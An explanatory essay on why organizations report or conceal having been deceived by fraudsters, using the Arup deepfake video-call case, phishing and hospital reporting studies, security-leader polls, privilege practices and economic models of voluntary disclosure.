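# What makes organizations disclose or hide that they were deceived

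## What does it mean for an organization to disclose that it was deceived?

A deceived organization is a firm, public body or charity whose staff or systems acted on a falsehood that an outsider planted, to its own loss or someone else's. Criminals have long posed as executives, suppliers, lawyers or job applicants to get staff to send money, hand over data or let in someone who should not be there. Once an organization finds out, it has to decide whom to tell. Some go to the police at once, others tell only their bank, and some tell nobody, so police forces, regulators and researchers see only part of the problem. This matters more now that criminals can copy a colleague's face or voice with cheap AI tools, because nobody can say how often they do so without some idea of how many victims keep quiet.

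### The Arup case

The London-based engineering firm Arup is a well-documented example. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee had doubts but put them aside after joining a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. Hong Kong's Secretary for Security later explained in a written answer to a legislator (*LCQ9*, June 2024) that the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage of the officer, so there was no real exchange with the employee. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design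 firm* that the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), and realized what had happened only after checking with head office.

The police received a report on 29 January. Within a week they had told the press about the amount, the transfers and the fake meeting, but not the company's name, as Hong Kong Free Press (2024) noted. They wanted to publicize the method, and according to Kong, in *Everyone looked real*, they highlighted the case because it was the first of its kind in the city and the sum was large. The Financial Times first named Arup on 17 May, three and a half months after the report, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. Arup then confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. It also told the South China Morning Post, for *UK multinational Arup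 confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, that it had notified the police in January. It would not confirm the loss, as ENR reported in *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*. Arup (2024) did so in December, when it announced its annual results and put the fraud "along with its associated costs" at £25.4 million. HK$200 million was worth roughly £20 million at the time, so the aftermath may have cost several million more.

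An organization discloses that it was deceived when it volunteers the news. When a journalist, a court or the criminals reveal it, "exposure" is the better word. Arup promptly told the police about the deception, but publicly it only confirmed what a newspaper had already found out. A firm can also disclose part of the story. Between February and December 2024, the public learned the method, Arup's name and the confirmed cost at three separate times and from different people.

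### Who gets told

Eight audiences may have an interest in the news, and each can do something different with it.

| Audience | What it can do with the news | What happened at Arup |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Stop further payments, start an inquiry | The employee checked with head office after the transfers |
| Bank | Try to freeze or recall the money | No word of it in Arup's note on the fraud in its accounts |
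| Insurer | Pay a claim, or refuse it | No word of it in the same note |
| Police | Trace the money, warn others | A report on 29 January 2024 |
| Regulator | Check whether the firm met its legal duties | No word of it in the same note |
| Affected people | Protect themselves against misuse of their data | Arup believes that no personal data got out |
| Investors | Judge the loss and the management | No outside shareholders: trusts hold the equity for employees |
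| Public, including other firms | Learn the method, judge the firm | Method in February, name in May, cost in December |

An organization that tells one audience it was deceived has not necessarily told the others. The Secretary for Security did not name the firm in his answer of 26 June, almost six weeks after Arup had publicly confirmed its part. In the United States, prosecutors have charged three people with taking about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026 by using AI to impersonate real people. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) identifies several alleged victims only by trade and place: a hospital system in Missouri, a pet food company in Florida, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts, and a technology company in Britain. The authorities evidently know who these organizations are, but a customer reading the coverage would not.

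Some channels let organizations report deception without telling the public. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a site where companies can report voice cloning and other attacks in confidence, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. A firm that uses it has told MITRE but not the public. So knowing that a firm "reported" a fraud means little without knowing to whom.

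### Kinds of deception, and how they differ from a break-in

Security specialists mostly classify events by what happens to computers and data. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definitions from a yearly survey of such events by the telecoms company Verizon. An incident is a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident that ends in the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party. In ordinary usage, an intrusion means entering a system without permission, which may not lead to a breach.

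On a plain reading, Arup suffered none of these. In *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), its chief information officer, Rob Greig, told the World Economic Forum that he would call the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". Social engineering means manipulating people rather than machines. Greig said the criminals had compromised no systems and touched no data. An employee with the authority to pay made the payments.

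Business email compromise (BEC) is the most familiar kind of deception. A criminal poses as an executive, supplier or adviser, often from a hijacked mailbox, to redirect a payment or obtain data. The FBI recorded $3 billion in losses from BEC in 2025. BEC is also an intrusion when the criminal has broken into a mailbox, and a breach when that mailbox holds other people's data. If the criminal only registers a lookalike address, there is no intrusion or breach, but the firm loses just as much.

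A cloned voice or video serves the same purpose as the forged email, but victims also believe they are hearing or seeing the real person. A firewall cannot stop a phone call to the accounts department. In the American case, as Heaton describes it, a fake chief executive would call about a confidential deal, and a fake lawyer would then call with the bank details, which seemed to confirm the first call. The defendants have not been convicted on these charges. The alleged victims include hospitals and banks, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars.

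A fake employee applies under a false identity, perhaps with an AI-made photograph or an altered face at the interview, and the employer then issues them a laptop and password. System logs show an authorized user doing authorized things. Whether this counts as an intrusion depends partly on how the term is defined, so a firm that would prefer not to report it can argue that no intrusion occurred. If the impostor copies customer records, however, the firm probably has a breach as well.

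Supplier fraud leaves the least trace, because the payment looks like any other paid bill in the victim's books. A criminal invoices for goods that nobody delivered, or poses as a real supplier and sends new bank details. When the false details arrive by email, the fraud is also business email compromise (BEC), so the categories overlap.

Any of these is AI-enabled deception if the deceiver used AI to make the false message, voice, video, document or identity, but the type of fraud stays the same.

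Much of the best evidence on whether organizations admit failures comes from data breaches and from ransomware, in which criminals lock an organization's files or threaten to publish them unless it pays. Breach-notification laws require an organization that exposed personal data to tell the affected people, a regulator or both. Legislatures passed these laws at different times in different places, so researchers can compare firms that had to disclose with firms that did not. The motives for hiding a breach carry over reasonably well to deception, since embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and worry about customers are much the same whether a firm lost a database or sent money to a fraudster.

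Firms probably face less pressure to disclose a fraudulent payment than a data breach. Stolen data can surface on a criminal forum, and a ransomware gang may announce its own success, but a fraudster who has received HK$200 million has no such reason to publicize it. A fraudulent payment should therefore be easier to hide, and disclosure rates from breach studies are more likely to overstate than understate how often firms disclose payment fraud.

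### From event to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public AI incident database as a funnel. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize the part that AI played, a record must exist and survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must capture the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. Their funnel covers AI harms of every sort. For a deceived organization the path comes down to five stages:

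1. The victim notices the deception.
2. Someone recognizes the method, including any use of AI.
3. The person who noticed tells someone inside the organization.
4. The organization tells someone outside it.
5. The people or software behind a database find the report and accept it.

The order of the stages can vary, since the police may be the ones to work out the method, but an event that fails at any stage isn't counted, at least as a case of AI-enabled deception. Arup reached the first stage, noticing the deception, only after the fifteenth transfer. An employer might never notice a competent impostor on its payroll, because the impostor might never fail a check.

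Attribution means recognizing that AI was used, and records of even a well-known case can omit it. According to IBTimes UK's *Company Loses $25 Million in Deepfake Scam*, Hong Kong police filed the Arup report under "obtaining property by deception". That category covers any con trick. In Arup's *Financial Statement 2024*, the chair wrote of "fake voice, signatures and images". But the note on the same fraud in Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports for the year ended 31 March 2025* (2025) mentions only an attack that management believes was "social engineering led", so anyone relying on that note alone would count the case as an ordinary fraud.

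Official counts of deception miss cases that nobody recognizes or that never reach the police. Hong Kong police have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. They found one of the three through their own intelligence work, when they broke up a gang suspected of using a face-swapping program to borrow money from finance companies under stolen identities. The legislator who had asked for the figures cited a study that found a tenfold yearly rise in deepfake scams in the city. Both numbers may be accurate, because the police count leaves out cases that were never recognized or never reached them, and a study of this sort may well include failed attempts.

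The third stage depends on an employee's willingness to own up, and the fourth on the organization's. At the last stage, a record can still omit the organization's name. *Deepfake Scam Causes $25 Million Loss, Prompts Security Innovation from Ethereum Co-founder* (2024), an entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, described the Arup loss in February 2024 as that of "a company". In the separate AI Incident Database, which volunteers fill mostly with news reports, *Company Loses Millions After Employee Duped By Video Call Deepfakes* (2024) is one of 30 reports under a single incident that now names Arup.

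Losses compound from stage to stage. If 70% of events got through each of the five stages, which seems generous, about 17% (0.7⁵) would reach a database.

### How missing cases distort the picture

A low reporting rate would do limited harm if the unreported cases resembled the reported ones. Suppose criminals deceive 1,000 organizations in a year and use AI against 200 of them (these numbers are invented). If every victim were equally likely to report, and 14% did, the police would hear of 28 AI cases and 112 others. Multiplying both counts by seven would give roughly the true totals.

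Now suppose that firms report 30% of the AI cases and 10% of the rest, perhaps because falling for a deepfake seems more excusable than falling for a misspelt email. The police then receive reports of 60 AI cases and 80 others. The total is still 140, but AI now accounts for 43% of reports when its true share is 20%. Suppose also that victims and police recognize the AI in only half of the 60. Police files then show 30 AI cases out of 140, or 21%, which is close to the true share only because the two errors happen to offset each other. If everyone learned to spot deepfakes the following year, the recorded number would double to 60 with no increase in crime.

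Mengesha and colleagues found a distortion of this kind in Verizon's figures for the financial sector. Among organizations with 1,000 or more employees, about 87% of recorded incidents were confirmed breaches in one year and about 96% in the next, compared with 28% and 34% for the sector as a whole. They think the likelier explanation is that large firms have legal duties to disclose breaches and so investigate them thoroughly, often with outside help, but settle lesser incidents internally, so Verizon's contributors never hear of them. It is hard to believe that the largest institutions are so much worse at stopping an attack before data leaks.

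### Reporting rate, mandatory notification and safe harbour

The reporting rate is the share of the incidents victims notice that they report to a particular authority. If the 1,000 organizations in the example noticed only 700 of the deceptions and reported 140 to the police, the reporting rate to the police would be 140 ÷ 700, or 20%, although the police would know of only 14% of all the deceptions. The rate for a regulator or an insurer could be quite different. A survey can estimate a reporting rate by asking victims what they did, but this leaves out frauds that nobody noticed.

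Mandatory notification is a legal duty to tell a particular audience about a particular kind of event, usually within a deadline. The main example is breach-notification laws, which apply when personal data is exposed. They would not cover a payment like Arup's, with no data lost. Mengesha and colleagues list newer laws on AI incidents in the European Union, California and New York. These place the duty on companies that develop AI systems or, in some European cases, deploy them, not on a firm that loses money to someone else's deepfake.

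A safe harbour is a rule that protects those who meet a condition, such as prompt reporting, from some penalty or liability. Leniency is weaker. An organization that reports its own violation is still penalized, but less severely. A deceived organization may want either, because it can also be at fault, for instance if it handled other people's data carelessly. Both measures, like mandatory notification, act mainly at the fourth stage, on an organization that already knows, so they do little when an employee has realized the mistake and told no one.

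## Why do employees and managers keep a deception inside the organization?

An organization can't decide whether to disclose a deception until someone inside it speaks up. The first to know is usually the person who clicked the link, approved the payment or hired the impostor. That person may tell a manager or the security team, who may tell an executive, who may tell the board, often with a lawyer involved along the way. Any of these people can decide not to pass the news on, and their reasons differ.

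### The person who was fooled

Many companies test their staff with simulated phishing, harmless copies of the emails criminals use to trick people into opening a link or typing in a password. Because the company sends the emails itself, it knows how many people received, fell for and reported them, which nobody knows for real attacks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large research university, which sent 192,840 test emails to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%. Much of the reporting came from the same people. Employees who had reported one test email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else.

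A 5.6% reporting rate is enough for a firm to learn of a mass mailing. If 50 people receive the same email and each has a 5.6% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 94%. But a criminal who poses as the chief financial officer approaches one employee, as at Arup. No colleague has seen the message, so the firm finds out only when that employee reports it or someone queries the accounts.

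Staff are also less likely to report a convincing fake. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* cites a study in which employees reported the most believable phishing emails less often than the obvious ones. This is partly inevitable, because people who believe an email see nothing to report, but it is a problem for organizations that hope staff will flag well-made AI fakes.

Reporting a suspicious email is easier than admitting to having fallen for it, and most phishing figures do not separate the two. The company studied in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) separated them with a checkbox beside its reporting button, which employees could tick if they had also opened the attachment or visited the link.

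Some employees stay silent because they misunderstand what happened. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, ran an experiment on 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and then interviewed 25 of them, most of whom had failed at least two of three phishing tests. A few thought the training page that appeared after their mistake meant the IT department had blocked a real attack, which would give them no reason to call IT.

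Others keep quiet because they are afraid. *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026) quotes a security manager at the software company Bitdefender, who says that staff who feel they must be perfect can wait hours before reporting a click, while the intruder steals passwords and moves through the network. A practitioner writing for ISC2 (2025), a professional association for security staff, recalls that employees' hesitation delayed the response to incidents and occasionally let real threats through. These are anecdotes, and the best measurements of this fear come from hospitals, where nurses have to report their own mistakes.

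The review *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* includes a survey of 251 nurses in seven Iranian hospitals. About half had experienced an error, and 71% had not reported it. They worried about blame, demotion and financial penalties. In Ethiopia, according to *Critical Incident Disclosing Behaviors and Associated Factors among Nurses*, the odds of reporting were 55% lower among nurses who feared sanctions from their managers and 73% lower among those who feared legal penalties. Neither survey can prove that fear caused nurses to stay silent, because hiding a mistake may well make them more fearful.

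A single bad reaction to a report may be enough to stop employees from reporting. In *Patient safety culture in Chinese nursing homes*, a nurse said that one department responded to a report of a resident's fall by asking why the staff had not been more careful, and that nobody there was willing to report after that. The homes' staff scored their safety culture highly, at 86.5%, yet the formally documented reporting rate was 5.3%.

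### Whether punishing people who click makes them hide it

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, surveyed professionals who run security awareness programs and found that more than 90% of organizations used some kind of sanction. In a later CREST experiment, participants who fell for phishing lost part of their performance payment. They became less likely to fall for it, but they also felt more anxious and less fairly treated. According to CREST, critics had long argued that punishment reduces reporting in the long run, but some of these claims had not been tested directly.

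In a Swiss experiment, Lain and colleagues sent some employees a warning after they failed a phishing test, copied their manager, and threatened mandatory training after a second failure. Among people who had failed at least one test, 14.0% of the warned group went on to give up their passwords twice, against 23.6% of a control group that never learned it had failed. The shares who gave up their passwords in response to all three emails were 1.5% and 7.9%. However, employees who only saw a training page after failing protected their passwords about as well as the warned group, though they clicked on more links. Lain and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from the reminder. If so, a company can get much of the benefit without copying in the manager.

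At the university, however, Hydari and colleagues found that employees who engaged with the training page after a click were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. They suspect that a test without consequences emboldens some people.

These experiments all measured who falls for a fake, but not whether punishment makes employees slower to admit they fell for a real one. The hospital evidence suggests that it does. Whether punishment is worthwhile probably depends on the attack. Against mass phishing, a small drop in clicks may be worth some resentment. After a fraudulent payment, however, the firm needs the employee who made it to speak up while the bank can still stop the money, and a policy that makes that employee hesitate for a day could cost far more than it saves.

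### From the security team to the board

If the employee does speak up, the news reaches managers who have their own reputations to protect. In July 2025 the security company VikingCloud polled 200 security leaders at director level or above in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. *Nearly 80% of Cybersecurity Leaders Fear...* reports that 48% had not told their executive leadership or board about a "material" incident in the past year, and 86% of these had held back more than one. *Cyber Breaches Go Unreported as AI-Driven Threats Surge* (ProgramBusiness, 2025) adds that 22% admitted to concealing five or more. The leading reasons were fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public or drew in regulators (44%) and worry that the leadership would punish rather than help (40%).

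The 48% is hard to take at face value. In the same poll, only 59% of the leaders said their company had suffered a successful attack that year. If the withheld incidents were all successful attacks, about four in five of the companies hit (48 ÷ 59) had a security leader who kept one from top leadership, which seems implausible. Many respondents probably counted lesser events. Scott Kimpel, a lawyer, told Cybersecurity Dive that VikingCloud had not defined "material", and that many companies' response plans require staff to tell the board only in very limited circumstances, so some of these leaders may have been following the plan. And 43% of the respondents held top executive posts themselves, so it is unclear whom they had failed to tell.

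The sample is also small. Even if VikingCloud had drawn its 200 leaders at random, the margin of error on the 48% would be about seven percentage points. If only those who had withheld an incident gave reasons, the margin on the 40% and the 44% would be about ten points, so the poll cannot show which fear is more common.

### Orders to keep quiet

Bitdefender has asked security staff whether anyone had told them to keep a breach confidential when they believed it should be reported. Across three polls, the share who said yes appears to have risen sharply and then levelled off. Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023) reports the first result, and Bitdefender's *Survey of 1,200 Security Professionals Finds Over Half Pressured to Stay Silent* (2025) and *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026)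 report the other two. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) dates the first figure to 2024, but the poll is from 2023.

| Poll | Respondents | Size of their firms | Countries | Told to keep a breach quiet | Percentage of whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 400 | 1,000 or more staff | France, Germany, Italy, UK, US, Spain | 42% | All respondents |
| 2025 | 1,200 | 500 or more staff | Singapore in place of Spain | 57.6% | All respondents |
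| 2026 | 1,201 | 500 or more staff | As in 2025 | 55.2% | Those with an incident in the past 12 months |

The three polls are not directly comparable. Spain, which had one of the lower rates in 2023 (34.8%), was replaced by Singapore, which had the highest in 2025 (75.7%). A simple average of the five countries in both polls rises from about 43% to 54%, so the change of country accounts for nearly a third of the apparent increase. Including smaller firms may also have raised or lowered the overall rate.

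The 2026 figure has a different base. Sussman says roughly half of the 1,200 respondents had had an incident, so the 55.2% comes to about 330 people, or 28% of the whole sample. Respondents with no recent incident might have remembered being ordered to keep quiet in an earlier year, so the figure comparable to 2025 could be higher than 28% by an unknown amount. Pressure to keep quiet may have risen or fallen since 2023.

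The wording could also cover innocent cases. Firms routinely tell staff to keep an ongoing investigation confidential, and an analyst who thinks the authorities should know may not hear that the legal department has already told them. In 2023 Bitdefender also asked what respondents had done, and 30% said they had kept a breach confidential. That is closer to an admission, but it still doesn't show whether the firm as a whole stayed silent.

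Bitdefender and VikingCloud both sell security products, and alarming results help to sell them. The answers may still be accurate, and an online poll of this kind can show that an experience is not rare. Managers and ordinary security staff gave Bitdefender similar answers in 2026 (56.8% and 53.5%), which makes it less likely that the complaints come only from disgruntled junior staff. American respondents have also ranked first or second every time, at around 70%. But the polls count people, not incidents, and don't show how many deceptions a given organization kept to itself. They also cover breaches of all kinds, although business email compromise with a loss of money or data was the second most common incident in the 2026 poll, at 35.9%.

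### Advice to write nothing down

Once lawyers get involved, knowledge of the deception may stay with a few people, who may never write much of it down. In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's documents. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to get legal advice, so lawyers try to bring as much of an investigation as possible under it.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers who specialize in breaches and the forensic investigators who work with them. Almost every lawyer had clients hire the investigators through a three-way contract that included the law firm. Above all, the lawyers wanted to keep findings that pointed to the client's own mistakes out of writing. Most also restricted strategic discussions to a small group of decision makers. Employees who knew the systems best often had to leave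 a call once they had shared what they knew.

A victim can end up in a lawyer-led response without choosing it. One investigator said that many emergency numbers on cyber insurance policies go straight to a law firm. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that lawyers often advise investigators not to write down remediation steps or produce formal reports. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes one law firm's published suggestion to consider having no investigative reports at all. The pressure to avoid written records may be growing, since Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warns that recent court decisions have made breach documents harder to protect.

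These lawyers are guarding against lawsuits, and may well also advise the client to notify a regulator. Privilege covers communications rather than the underlying facts, so it does not remove a legal duty to report. But leaving details unwritten can mean losing information that others need later. If nobody writes down how a caller persuaded the accounts department, no one can establish a year later whether the voice was cloned. The effect is probably weaker for payment fraud than for data breaches, because a firm that lost only its own money has fewer people who might sue it.

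### Why more reports can be good news

When managers succeed in getting staff to report mistakes, their units appear to make more of them. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, ran into this problem in a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units. Detected errors were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her paper. She had expected units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer errors. The best units seemed to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

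Edmondson then sent in a second researcher to observe and interview the staff, without telling him her results or hypotheses. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses described mistakes as normal to document. In a punitive unit, a nurse described being "made to feel like a two-year-old" after making an error, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. She called the climate in the open units "psychological safety". It varied between wards of the same hospital, so she attributed it to small work groups and their managers rather than to the organization as a whole.

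Eight units is a small sample, and a count of detected errors doesn't show how many went undetected. The explanation rests largely on the interviews, but it is convincing. In an invented example, staff at one firm fall for 20 deceptions in a year and report 15, while staff at another fall for 30 and report 5. The first firm's board sees three times as many incidents, although the firm was fooled less often and only 5 cases went unreported, compared with 25 at the second. A security chief whose bonus depends on a falling count has a reason to prefer that staff report fewer deceptions.

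Reports of deception can rise because more employees are being deceived or because more of them are speaking up. Simulated phishing can help distinguish the two, because the firm knows how many people clicked. If a growing share of those who clicked admit it, a rise in reports of real deceptions is at least partly a sign of candor.

### What raises internal reporting

Hospitals have tried far more remedies than companies have, and most of the effect sizes come from hospitals. In the randomized trial in *Effectiveness of an educational intervention to improve the safety culture*, primary care staff attended a two-hour workshop, recorded and analyzed incidents for 15 days and received feedback. Their odds of reporting three or more events were 13.75 times those of the control group. The trial supports a substantial effect, but the confidence interval (2.41 to 354) is too wide to establish its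 size. Some of the gain may also come from the 15 days of recording, which were part of the training.

*Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, a controlled study, found that junior doctors' incident reports rose from 19 in the eight months before a patient-safety course to 44 in the eight months after it began, and stayed at that level for another eight months. The number of doctors who said they had reported something did not change significantly, so the course seems to have drawn more reports from people already inclined to make them. Doctors who had not taken the course also reported more, which may mean the habit spread or something else in the hospital had changed.

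Pediatric residents in a third hospital study, *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, initially filed an average of 0.6 reports a month. The average rose to 5.8 after extra education, 8.8 after senior leaders became involved, 12.3 after residents began hearing the results of their reports, and 16.6 with a financial incentive. Each measure was added to the earlier ones, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

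Confidentiality and convenience may help too. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites a hospital where incident reports rose by 33.6% after it introduced an anonymous, confidential electronic system. Asked what would make them report, the study's nurses most often chose a no-blame policy (59.1%), anonymous or confidential reporting (58.6%) and an assurance that a report would not affect their appraisal (57.3%). Fewer chose a shorter form (48.7%). *Paramedic Willingness to Report Violence* found that willingness to report violence more than doubled at a Canadian ambulance service after it let paramedics report at the scene. A key driver was the paramedics' belief that a report would change something. Paramedics were reporting what others had done to them, which is easier than admitting a mistake, but an employee who reports being deceived does both.

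Evidence from companies is thinner. Lain and colleagues promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, and found no significant difference in the number of reports. Most of those interviewed said that a prize would not influence them, and some saw reporting as part of the job. The practitioner at ISC2 credits a change of tone, saying employees became more willing to report once the security team made clear that it preferred false alarms to silence. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on a phishing test and seeing the training page raised the chance of reporting the next test by only about 0.8 percentage points. A page that explicitly urged staff to report largely eliminated the tendency to click again, but that shows greater caution, and a company would have to measure separately whether staff admit to being deceived.

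## When does silence pay for a firm that knows it was deceived?

Once news of a deception reaches the people who can act on it, they have to weigh the cost of reporting against the cost of keeping quiet. Suppose they are deciding whether to go to the police, knowing that the story may then become public. Reporting pays when

R + p × E > C

R is the money the firm can expect to get back by reporting, perhaps from a bank that freezes the payment or an insurer that requires a police report. C is the cost of reporting, made up of damage to reputation, legal costs and staff time. If the firm says nothing, p is the chance that the story gets out anyway, and E is the extra cost if it does. E is usually larger than C, because customers who learn of the fraud from someone else may also conclude that the firm tried to hide it.

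### A worked case

In this invented case, a manufacturer pays $2 million to a criminal posing as a supplier and discovers the mistake the next morning. Its managers think a quick report gives them a 30% chance of recovering the money, so the expected recovery, R, is $600,000. They expect reporting to cost $400,000 in lost business, $100,000 in legal fees and claims, and $50,000 in staff time, so the total cost, C, is $550,000. If they stay silent, they put the chance of exposure at 5% and its cost at $1.5 million, so the expected cost of exposure, p × E, is $75,000. They report because the expected benefit, R + p × E, is $675,000, which is more than the $550,000 cost.

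If they discover the mistake a month later, the money is probably gone and R is close to zero. Reporting is now worth $75,000 and still costs $550,000, so the same managers keep quiet. An employee who delays admitting the mistake can therefore affect whether the firm reports it, as well as how much the firm loses.

Different rules act on different terms. The table shows what each would do in the month-old case.

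| Kind of rule | Term it changes | Effect once the money has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Faster recall of payments | R | None, because it helps only firms that notice in time |
| Fine for concealment | E | The firm reports if the fine exceeds $9.5 million |
| Inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | p | The firm reports if p rises from 5% to about 37% |
| Confidential reporting | Reputational part of C | C falls to $150,000 at best, and the firm stays silent |
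| Safe harbour | Legal part of C | C falls to $450,000 at best, and the firm stays silent |
| Leniency | Some of the legal part of C | C stays above $450,000, and the firm stays silent |
| Shorter form | Staff time in C | C stays above $500,000, and the firm stays silent |
| Confidential reporting with a safe harbour | Reputational and legal parts of C | C falls to $50,000, and the firm reports |

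The fine has to be nearly five times the theft because the firm has only a 5% chance of paying it. An unenforced duty to report changes neither p nor E, although some firms will obey it simply because it is the law. Other numbers would give different thresholds, but a rule that cuts one cost can easily fail if the remaining costs are too high.

The inequality describes the firm's interests, but the people deciding may have different ones. A finance director who expects to lose his job over the payment will count that loss in C, even though the stolen money belonged to the firm.

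### Why silence should give a firm away

Damage to reputation depends on what outsiders would have believed if the firm had said nothing, although the worked case treats it as a fixed sum. The economists who first studied this concluded that a firm should gain nothing by staying silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller need not state the number of apples but cannot lie about it. If the label is blank, a buyer should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by promising at least three. By the same reasoning, a buyer should take a promise of at least six apples to mean exactly six, so the seller can do no better than print the true number.

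Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Kevin Smith of Stanford illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then does better by revealing their grades, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, and so on down to 2.0. The same would happen with fraud if every firm knew exactly what it had lost and everyone else knew that it knew. Firms that had lost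 nothing would say so, and those with small losses would follow to avoid being mistaken for firms with larger ones. Only the worst-hit firm would have no reason to disclose, and customers could infer its loss from its silence. A ban on lying would then be enough to bring the losses to light without a disclosure law.

Real firms do keep deceptions quiet, so some assumption must fail. Grossman assumed that disclosure costs nothing, but if it has a cost, some firms will stay silent. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and disclosure costs c. If all firms below a threshold t stay silent, investors value a silent firm at the group's average, t/2. A firm worth exactly t gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when t = 2c. With a disclosure cost of 0.05, the least valuable 10% of firms would therefore stay silent.

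Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". That assumption is harder to defend for fraud, because nobody can verify that a company has reported every fraud it knows about.

### How doubt about what a firm knows protects it

Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers would withhold news whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. One of his answers is that outsiders can't be sure the managers have any news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors who hear nothing don't know whether the managers are ignorant or hiding something, so they can't treat silence as the worst news.

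A simple example shows how much this protects the firm. Suppose the firm's value, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The firm knows v with probability q and otherwise knows nothing. A firm that knows v stays silent if v is below some threshold t, to be determined.

Investors then face a mixture of silent firms. Ignorant firms make up 1 − q of all firms and are worth 1/2 on average. Firms hiding bad news make up q × t of all firms and are worth t/2 on average. Since investors cannot tell them apart, they value every silent firm at the average of the mixture:

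[(1 − q) × 1/2 + q × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

A firm worth exactly t must do equally well by speaking and by keeping quiet, or the threshold would lie somewhere else. Speaking earns it t, so the average above must also equal t. Multiplying out gives

q × t² + 2(1 − q) × t − (1 − q) = 0

If s is the square root of 1 − q, the positive solution is

t = s / (1 + s)

When q is 0.75, s is 0.5 and t is one third, so the worst third of informed firms stay silent. When q is 0.96, s is 0.2 and t is one sixth. The share of all firms, informed or not, that stay silent is exactly s, so a fraction 1 − s of the silent firms are hiding something.

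| Chance that the firm knows (q) | Informed firms that stay silent (t) | All firms that are silent (s) | Silent firms that are hiding bad news (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 9% | 10% | 90% |

Informed firms can benefit from silence even when outsiders have little doubt that they are informed. Between the second and third rows, the chance that a firm is ignorant falls from 25% to 4%, but the share of informed firms that stay silent only halves. When outsiders are 99% sure that a firm knows its own position, about one in eleven informed firms still stays silent, and these are the firms with the worst news. Their silence also hurts ignorant firms, which investors in the second row value at one third, although they are worth one half on average.

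Silence hides fraud particularly well. In a given month, most firms have no fraud to report, and some have paid a criminal without noticing. Neither group can prove that it isn't hiding a fraud it knows about, so a firm that has noticed and says nothing looks just like them. Silence works less well when a real supplier complains publicly about unpaid bills. Convincing AI fakes could make it work better, because it is easier to believe that a firm never noticed a good forgery.

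The theory assumes that managers care only about today's share price, but Smith notes that firms forecast bad news more often than such models can explain. He suggests that some managers want a reputation for candor and that others fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news.

### What happened to firms that others exposed

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, tested the theory on 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as disclosed if the firm announced it before outsiders found out or at the same time (143 cases), and as withheld if the firm had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed it (47 cases). In the other 86, an outsider found the attack and the firm said it was immaterial or did not respond.

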